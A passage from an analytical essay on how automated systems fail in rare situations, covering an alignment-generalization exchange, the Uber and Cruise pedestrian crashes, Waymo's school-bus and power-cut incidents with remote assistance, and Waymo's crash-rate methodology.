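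This argument does not address the ordinary harm from rare errors, as the commenter admits in the first step. The commenter also pointed out a gap in it, which is that a system's abilities might generalize to new situations while its motivation does not. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right reply. A system can have an excellent model of what people want without having been built to act on it.

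To show that motivation is the harder of the two, he considered a system with unlimited data and computing power, which could predict the world as well as anything can by reasoning about the exact physical state of the universe. Its designers would still have to tell it what to do, and translating human wishes, with all their odd cases, into instructions would be as hard as before. If the system learns what people value from data that does not quite reflect their values, better prediction only makes it better at matching the data. The same concern applies to reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training, if their errors are heavy-tailed.

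Wentworth saw a strong chance that good prediction would be enough in practice, given realistic amounts of data and computing power, and he put the probability that advanced AI would turn out aligned by default at 20% or more. But he objected that nobody had a good enough model to determine when prediction would stop being enough. The commenter largely agreed, and took the argument as a reason to work on the problem, since the stakes are high and nobody can be confident of the outcome.

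## Two crashes with pedestrians: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either car. Each car did roughly what its designers had built it to do, so we can learn more about design from these crashes than from a breakdown. The rare element was different in each crash.

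### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash second by second from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and one employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m. it was travelling at 44 mph, slightly under the speed limit, on a dry road with streetlights. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

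Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it often treated the relabelled object as stationary. It also treated objects labelled "other" as stationary, because that label had no typical goal.

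| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
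| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, which left ample room to stop. A few seconds of position data would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept discarding it.

Uber's designers had also made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software never assigned them the goal of crossing. In one passage, the NTSB gives this as the reason the system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Elsewhere, it explains that the system could recognize pedestrians, and might even predict a mid-block crossing from their speed if it kept the same label for long enough. Herzberg's label kept changing, which ruled out predicting her path this way and made the missing goal matter so much. The popular summary that the car could not recognize a jaywalker is therefore too simple.

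The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second delay, during which the software checked the hazard and the driver could take over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

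Uber's limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay, which is the best-known detail of the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 68 feet. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which would take about 87 feet, so under that cap the car could no longer avoid her. Because brakes take a moment to act, the car might still have hit her even with full braking, but much more slowly. Uber also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. Within both limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to roughly 35.

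The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from six seconds to one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and it named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about the well-known problem that people are poor at watching for rare failures.

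### A common event missing from the design

People often cross roads at night and away from crosswalks, but the rules that Uber's engineers had written did not account for crossings outside a crosswalk. Uber had experience with such crossings. Its drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers "routinely" (a later passage has "occasionally"), and Uber trained them for these encounters with motorized dummies. Its cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times.

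The unstable labels suggest that the software may have seen too few people walking beside bicycles in the dark, though the NTSB does not establish why the labels changed. The driver was looking down a third of the time, so an emergency at a random moment had about a one in three chance of happening while she was looking away.

In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and none had struck a pedestrian. In most encounters with jaywalkers, presumably the person was out of the car's way, the software classified the person consistently, or the driver was watching. The fatal combination of conditions was rare, but each condition was common, and Uber could have fixed any one of them without foreseeing the combination.

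### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

After the second crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with many of the technical passages blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timelines and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

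The robotaxi, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan. When the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She cleared the lane in time, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and later fled.

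The impact threw her onto the Nissan's hood and roof and then into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 21.5 feet ahead of it. The robotaxi hit her 0.78 seconds later. Its software had sent a braking command only a quarter of a second before the collision, and the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have avoided the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car hit her would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left 2.1 seconds to react, and a computer can react much faster than that. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a human driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only a driver at the quick end of that range would have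 stopped in time.

What happened next is not disputed. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the point of impact on the car from where it had last tracked nearby objects. The relevant sensors were lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car's body hid the woman from them, except for one raised leg that stuck out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

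The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but its standard response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, so even this response should have kept it there, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. It stood still for a twentieth of a second and then drove off with the woman underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and covered about 20 feet before stopping because the software detected that one wheel was turning out of step with the others. The software never identified the cause as her body resisting the car's motion. Her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

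The labels that were so important in Tempe mattered little in San Francisco. Exponent explains that after a collision, Cruise's software treated anything the car had hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person. The software responded wrongly because it had the wrong location.

### How rare was it?

Hit-and-run drivers rarely throw a pedestrian under the car in the next lane. This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. In a filing to regulators, Cruise estimated that its collision software could contribute to another crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles would be about 39% at the more frequent end of that range and about 5% at the other. The crash is therefore weak evidence for the more frequent end.

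Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year. If every mile carried the same risk, there would be between 30,000 and 300,000 such crashes annually, and even the lower figure would be alarming.

Miles are also the wrong unit for judging this software, because it acts only after a collision. A person under the car is extremely rare per mile driven but much less rare among collisions with pedestrians. The exact San Francisco sequence may never happen again, but any designer of post-collision software should expect cases in which the car has hit someone and the software has not located them.

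### When pulling over is the dangerous choice

Pulling over is normally sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco officials had complained for months about stranded Cruise cars, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this condition requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

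Suppose, using invented numbers, that pulling over after a minor collision prevents one unit of harm on average, except in one collision in 1,000, when someone is trapped under the car and moving it causes 10,000 units. Over 1,000 collisions, a default of pulling over would prevent 999 units of harm and cause 10,000. It would be much worse than staying put, even though pulling over is the right action 99.9% of the time.

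The default is dangerous because the car applies it without checking that nobody is underneath. Most of the time nobody is, so the check would change nothing, and a designer under pressure to keep traffic moving has a reason to leave it out. But in San Francisco the check would have required only a short wait. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and that it not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath.

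Uber's one-second delay was a default of the same kind. It was appropriate for every false alarm, but not when Herzberg was in the road. Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in needless hard braking, although by then its cars drove no faster than 25 mph.

Reversing a default can create a different hazard. In August 2024 Cruise recalled its software again because its cars sometimes braked unexpectedly. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* identifies the danger as a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. A car that always stopped hard, or always stayed where it was after a bump, would also fail in rare situations.

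### Rarity or bad engineering?

Critics of both companies argue that the crashes were ordinary failures of engineering and management, and that calling them rare events only excuses the people responsible.

For Tempe this is largely correct. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and that its head of operations doubled as safety manager. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10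 mph in the other three, so it would probably have saved her.

The case against Cruise is also substantial. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should not have accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that California's road rules require a driver to slow down in that situation. He also thinks Cruise removed the human drivers from its cars too early. Two weeks after the crash, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It had two reports of pedestrian crashes and two public reports of Cruise cars getting too close to people in crosswalks. Cruise's employees and chief executive both treated the rarity of the crash as a reason not to act. Employees called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive used the words "edge case" the next day to justify keeping the fleet on the road.

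But rarity and bad engineering both help explain the San Francisco crash. Cruise estimated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that all 950 of its cars had the defect. It was there on every trip but did no visible harm until a car met the one situation in which it mattered. Five million miles of driving had not exposed it, and tens of millions more might not have, so a good driving record was poor evidence about this part of the design.

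The rarity of the crash doesn't explain why Cruise failed to find the problem in some other way. Someone in a design meeting could easily have asked what the car would do if a person it had hit was underneath it, without having to imagine the Nissan. Exponent's own standard is also general: an alert human driver who felt an impact would not have driven on without finding out what it was. Not every human driver meets that standard, and the driver of the Nissan drove off. Cruise needed one broad rule, and a longer list of unusual accidents would not have replaced it.

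### What changed, and how the programmes ended

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two employees in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, accounted for jaywalkers, and braked hard even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her and stopped in time.

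Regulators did less. The NTSB found that only 16 developers had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California. It recommended making the reports compulsory but had no power to require them. The median had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, and the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer.

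Cruise got into trouble as much for what it left out of its account of the crash as for the crash itself. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Its staff tried to play the full video in those meetings, but Cruise said internet problems disrupted it in several of them, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging. On 24 October California suspended Cruise's permits, and two days later the company decided to halt its driverless cars everywhere.

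Cruise issued the recall in November, with new software meant to keep a car still when pulling over would be wrong. It said such crashes were already very infrequent but that it wanted to make them "even rarer" (Fortune, 2023). The chief executive resigned, and according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. GM, which had mostly left Cruise to run itself, took close control of it (Fortune, 2024). Cruise's cars returned to the road in May 2024 with human drivers supervising them. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would need and growing competition, and moved the work into driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars.

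## Human help for robotaxis: school buses in Austin and a power cut in San Francisco

A machine's weakness in rare situations matters much less if it can recognize that something is unusual and pass the decision to a person. Robotaxi companies depend on this arrangement, and in the winter of 2025–26 it failed in two ways at Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, asked a remote worker about it, and drove on because the worker answered wrongly. In San Francisco, so many cars requested help at once that the workers could not keep up.

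### How remote assistance works

Waymo's remote workers neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. The company described their job in a February 2026 letter that Senator Edward J. Markey's office published. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, and an available worker replies, usually within seconds. Questions range from whether the cabin is clean to which path to take around an obstacle. The car keeps control of its steering and brakes, can reject the advice, and usually resolves the situation before anyone replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 workers on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

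Koopman argues that this kind of help is safe only under four conditions:

1. The car has to know when to ask. This is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for.
2. The worker has to understand the scene, which may include things that happened before the request.
3. The worker needs enough time, and enough influence over the car, to resolve the problem.
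4. The company has to keep workers' mistakes rare, because the car often has no way to correct them.

Koopman says every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these. Like his definition of an edge case, this is nearly true by definition, but the list helps identify which part of the arrangement failed.

### School buses, September to December 2025

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off on the right. After news coverage of the incident, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA listed only this one report in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but reasoned that a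 fleet driving two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

Most of the other known cases came from Austin, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. In Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

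By then, Waymo had found a cause. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have long had features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Getting out of a bus's way is nearly always right, as pulling over after a minor collision was for Cruise's cars, but it is wrong when the bus is loading children.

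The same features had not caused this behaviour before August. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, so nearly all of those miles were driven on older software and provided little evidence about the new fault. A developer who improves a car's ordinary driving can break its behaviour in a rare situation without noticing.

Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, and the district complained in its letter of five violations since then. Some of the cars involved may not have received the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

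The head of NHTSA's defects office also emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would stop operating at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 3 December, NHTSA sent a longer list of questions, including what part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

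On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions, and said its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability matters because passing a bus illegally harms a child only if the car also fails to avoid the child. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

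To help with the engineering, the school district provided a parking lot and seven buses of different makes in early December for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. Waymo said the session was for collecting data on light patterns and conditions. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director as saying that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district's total was 24, five more than about eight weeks earlier. That period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, so the count doesn't clearly show that the fix had worked.

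In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that the recall identified the whole problem. The recall's explanation applies to cars that stop or slow for a bus and then move again, but in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault, though the district had counted 19 violations by then. The fix may therefore have left other causes in place.

Koopman also estimates that Waymo's cars were about ten times worse than human drivers around school buses. He divides the 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, which gives 12%, and compares this with a rate of about 1% for the city's human drivers. But robotaxis are on the road for much of the day. Waymo reports four million miles a week for 3,000 cars, which is more than 1,300 miles a week per car, about five times what a typical private car covers. Adjusting for mileage would reduce the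 gap to roughly twofold. The comparison is still crude, but it does not support Waymo's claim either, and the recall report contains no figures that would.

### The wrong answer of 12 January

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

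The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them with human drivers, and none hit anyone.

The car met Koopman's condition of knowing when to ask for help, and it had correctly stopped. The failure was in either the worker's view of the scene or the worker's judgement of it, and the NTSB has not said which. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the industry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, suggests that a slow connection might have given the worker outdated information. Waymo's typical delay for its American centres is about 150 milliseconds one way, which would hardly matter for a bus standing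 still with its signals on. The report also raises the question of whether the worker had an American driving licence. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold licences from there, but this worker was in Michigan.

The ability to reject bad advice, which Waymo says its cars have, offers limited protection against this kind of mistake. If a worker proposes a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can show that the path is blocked. In Austin, the car had asked about something it could not determine confidently enough itself, so it had little basis for overruling the answer. A more cautious design could require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car waiting for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. Either change would make cars wait somewhat longer at buses that had finished loading.

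### Did the fix work?

The NTSB opened its own investigation in January, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix was inadequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how large the majority is.

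Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March. The two statements are compatible, since the later incidents could all have happened between mid-November and March. If Waymo's statement is right, the improvement is probably real. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the recall query. At the previous autumn's rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time, so luck could not plausibly explain the absence of citations.

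A robotaxi gets a citation only if somebody catches the violation. Austin has cameras on every school bus, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, suggests that school districts consider installing cameras before robotaxis arrive. Without cameras, a clean record in a new city may only mean that violations went unrecorded.

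Even on the favourable reading, fixing how the robotaxis handled one situation took about half a year, although the situation was easy to describe and the law was clear. Few rare situations will get as much attention as this one, where a school district was supplying video of the failures and two federal agencies were asking questions.

### How many dangerous cases get through

Suppose a car would, without help, do something dangerous in a certain set of cases. It sends a request for help in 90% of them, and remote workers give the right answer to 95% of those requests. Human help then prevents 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the dangerous actions. The other 14.5% still happen, 10% because the car sends no request and 4.5% because the workers give a wrong answer.

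This cuts the danger to about a seventh. Most of the remaining danger comes from the car failing to ask for help, so even if workers never made a mistake, 10% of the dangerous cases would still get through. If workers stayed at 95% but the car asked in 99% of the dangerous cases, about 6% would get through.

The calculation understates the risk if the 95% was measured on ordinary requests. Workers may answer nearly all of those correctly because most are easy, but the dangerous cases are harder than average. Glare or a parked truck that hides a stop arm from the car's software can also hide it from a person looking through the same cameras. If workers are right in only 80% of the dangerous cases, 28% get through.

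One kind of overlap has the opposite effect. If workers would be right in 95% of all dangerous cases, and wrong only in cases where the car never asks for help, their mistakes add nothing to the total and only 10% of dangerous cases get through. The total rises when workers become less accurate on the cases that reach them.

Nobody outside the companies can replace these invented percentages with real ones. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote workers step in, and all seven refused to say. Waymo objected that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. That objection is fair, but it does not explain why the company should withhold the workers' error rate.

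Successful help also rarely becomes public, because a car that waits for a loading bus after a worker's correct answer doesn't get a ticket or make the news. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, and its crash record compares well with that of human drivers, so its remote workers must be resolving many requests correctly. The incident of 12 January shows that a worker's wrong answer can make a correctly stopped car drive on, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

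### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a person before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this one, the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

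The cars waited where they were, some in the middle of intersections. They made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to Waymo data that city officials cited at a hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Officials there also described at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo had earlier told the state regulator that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

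Emergency crews had a telephone line for getting such cars moved, but the surge overwhelmed it too, so both forms of human help failed at once. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* mentions one wait of 53 minutes.

Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next afternoon. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He called it an "operational management failure" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

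Any one car rarely meets a traffic light that has lost power, and it does little harm by pausing there. Most of the harm came from hundreds of cars pausing in the same part of the city on the same day, when ambulances and fire engines needed the roads. A test that sent one car at a time through such intersections could have gone perfectly without revealing this problem.

### Why the queue fails suddenly

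A help desk can work well for years and then fail in an afternoon. If 50 remote workers support 1,000 cars, and each request takes one worker 30 seconds, they can answer 100 requests a minute. A car that has sent a request stands still until it gets an answer.

On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour of driving. The whole fleet sends about 17 requests a minute, which keeps the workers busy only a sixth of the time.

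Now suppose that the power fails and each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 200 requests a minute, twice the 100 that the workers can handle. A queue forms, and as more cars stop to wait, fewer are driving and sending new requests. The queue stops growing once only 500 cars are driving, because they send 100 requests a minute. The other 500 are stopped, and since workers answer 100 of them each minute, the average wait is about five minutes.

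| Driving time between requests | Average time from request to answer | Share of the fleet standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 1% |
| 10 minutes | Under 40 seconds | 6% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 8 minutes | 80% |

The number of requests can rise sixfold, from one an hour to one every ten minutes, with almost no visible effect, but if it then doubles, half the fleet stops. A manager who watched only the waiting times would see little warning. Waymo had handled smaller power cuts well, but nobody could have told from them how close the system was to its limit without also tracking how busy the workers were.

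The real situation was probably worse in one respect. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also considered whether the power cut may have disrupted communications, or the cars may have rejected the advice they got. In its own account, Waymo mentions only the surge in requests.

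A company can deal with such a surge by adding workers, reducing requests or taking cars off the road. In the example, keeping up with a request every five minutes would take more than 90 workers instead of 50, and the company would need them within minutes. Halving the number of requests would have nearly the same effect. Waymo chose to reduce requests, and said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

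That is sensible if the cars were already handling dark signals well and most of the confirmations added nothing. The 7,000 crossings suggest as much, though Waymo has not said how many of them a person had confirmed. But the change also removes a human check. A car that requests help in 90% of dangerous cases may also have to request it in a great many harmless ones, and those extra requests fill the queue in a crisis. Raising the threshold for requests shortens the queue, but it also means that cars request help in fewer of the dangerous cases.

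Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for such surges, and to prepare for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he adds that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. If an earthquake disrupted the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, extra staff would be no use, and the cars would need to get out of the way without help.

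### Rare events and human attention

Even with enough time and a clear view, people are worse at handling an event when it is rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of chemical plants and other automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with those that were too difficult to automate. Operators then have to watch for trouble and take over when it comes, and the automation makes both jobs harder.

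People cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited research in which attention declined within about half an hour, even among people who were trying hard. Operators also lose skills they do not use, so one who has not controlled the plant by hand for a year has to do so again just when something is going wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

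Later experiments measured the effect of rarity itself. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, as a stand-in for screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among specialists reading mammograms, who missed 12% of cancers in a test where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the researchers mixed the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

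People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Highly experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

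Waymo's design avoids part of this problem. Its workers answer questions instead of watching a screen for failures, as the safety driver in Tempe had to. But the car has to detect the danger, and if it doesn't, no person is looking. Rarity could also affect the workers' answers, as it affects searching. If the true answer to a certain kind of question is nearly always "no", workers may come to expect it. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether this happened in Austin.

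Other companies' systems leave more room for workers to defer to the car. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request for help, and the worker can approve it or suggest another, much as the radiologists could accept or change a rating. The car still checks for obstacles before it moves, which protects against some bad approvals.

The problems that remote workers handle also change as the cars improve. Motional told Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that better software had cut this to about 6% by March 2026. Engineers will try to automate whatever comes up most often, so remote workers can't rely on years of practice with one kind of problem, and the problems that remain will tend to be unfamiliar to them too.

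Several companies have rules to limit fatigue. May Mobility, which also runs driverless vehicles, gives its remote workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Breaks help people stay alert but do not give them experience of rare situations. May Mobility also turns badly handled requests into simulations for training, which comes closer to what Bainbridge recommended.

Airports insert images of fake weapons into the scans that screeners see during ordinary shifts. A robotaxi company could similarly add questions about recorded school bus scenes, with known answers, to its workers' normal queue when they have time to spare. The workers would get practice, and the company would learn how often they are right in rare cases, which it can't learn from their record on everyday requests.

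## Waymo's crash record over 270 million miles

Waymo's mistakes at school buses and during the power cut happened in a fleet that hurts far fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same places, they were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and 82% fewer that injured anyone. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that weakness in rare situations makes an AI driver dangerous overall.

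The first percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo. The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. For injury crashes of any severity, the totals are about 1,024 expected and 183 observed.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

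The expected number of crashes is the human crash rate multiplied by the miles Waymo drove. Waymo takes the human rate from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and it leaves out freeways.

Waymo then adjusts for location, because crashes are more frequent in the dense parts of a city, where robotaxis do much of their driving. It weights each area by the miles it drove there. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 expected crashes but less than a third of the miles.

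A fair comparison must also count the same events for Waymo and for human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report even minor collisions to the federal government, while people often settle them without calling the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on comparing rates of injuries and airbag deployments. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. It makes no such correction for serious crashes, so any that go unreported make human drivers look safer than they are.

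A subtler mistake is to compare crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so this comparison makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are. Waymo's own comparison counts crashed vehicles for both its cars and human drivers.

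Waymo's researchers have published this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a peer-reviewed journal. Their most recent paper there, from 2025, compared 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The current figures use the same method and cover nearly five times the distance.

### How far off could the figures be?

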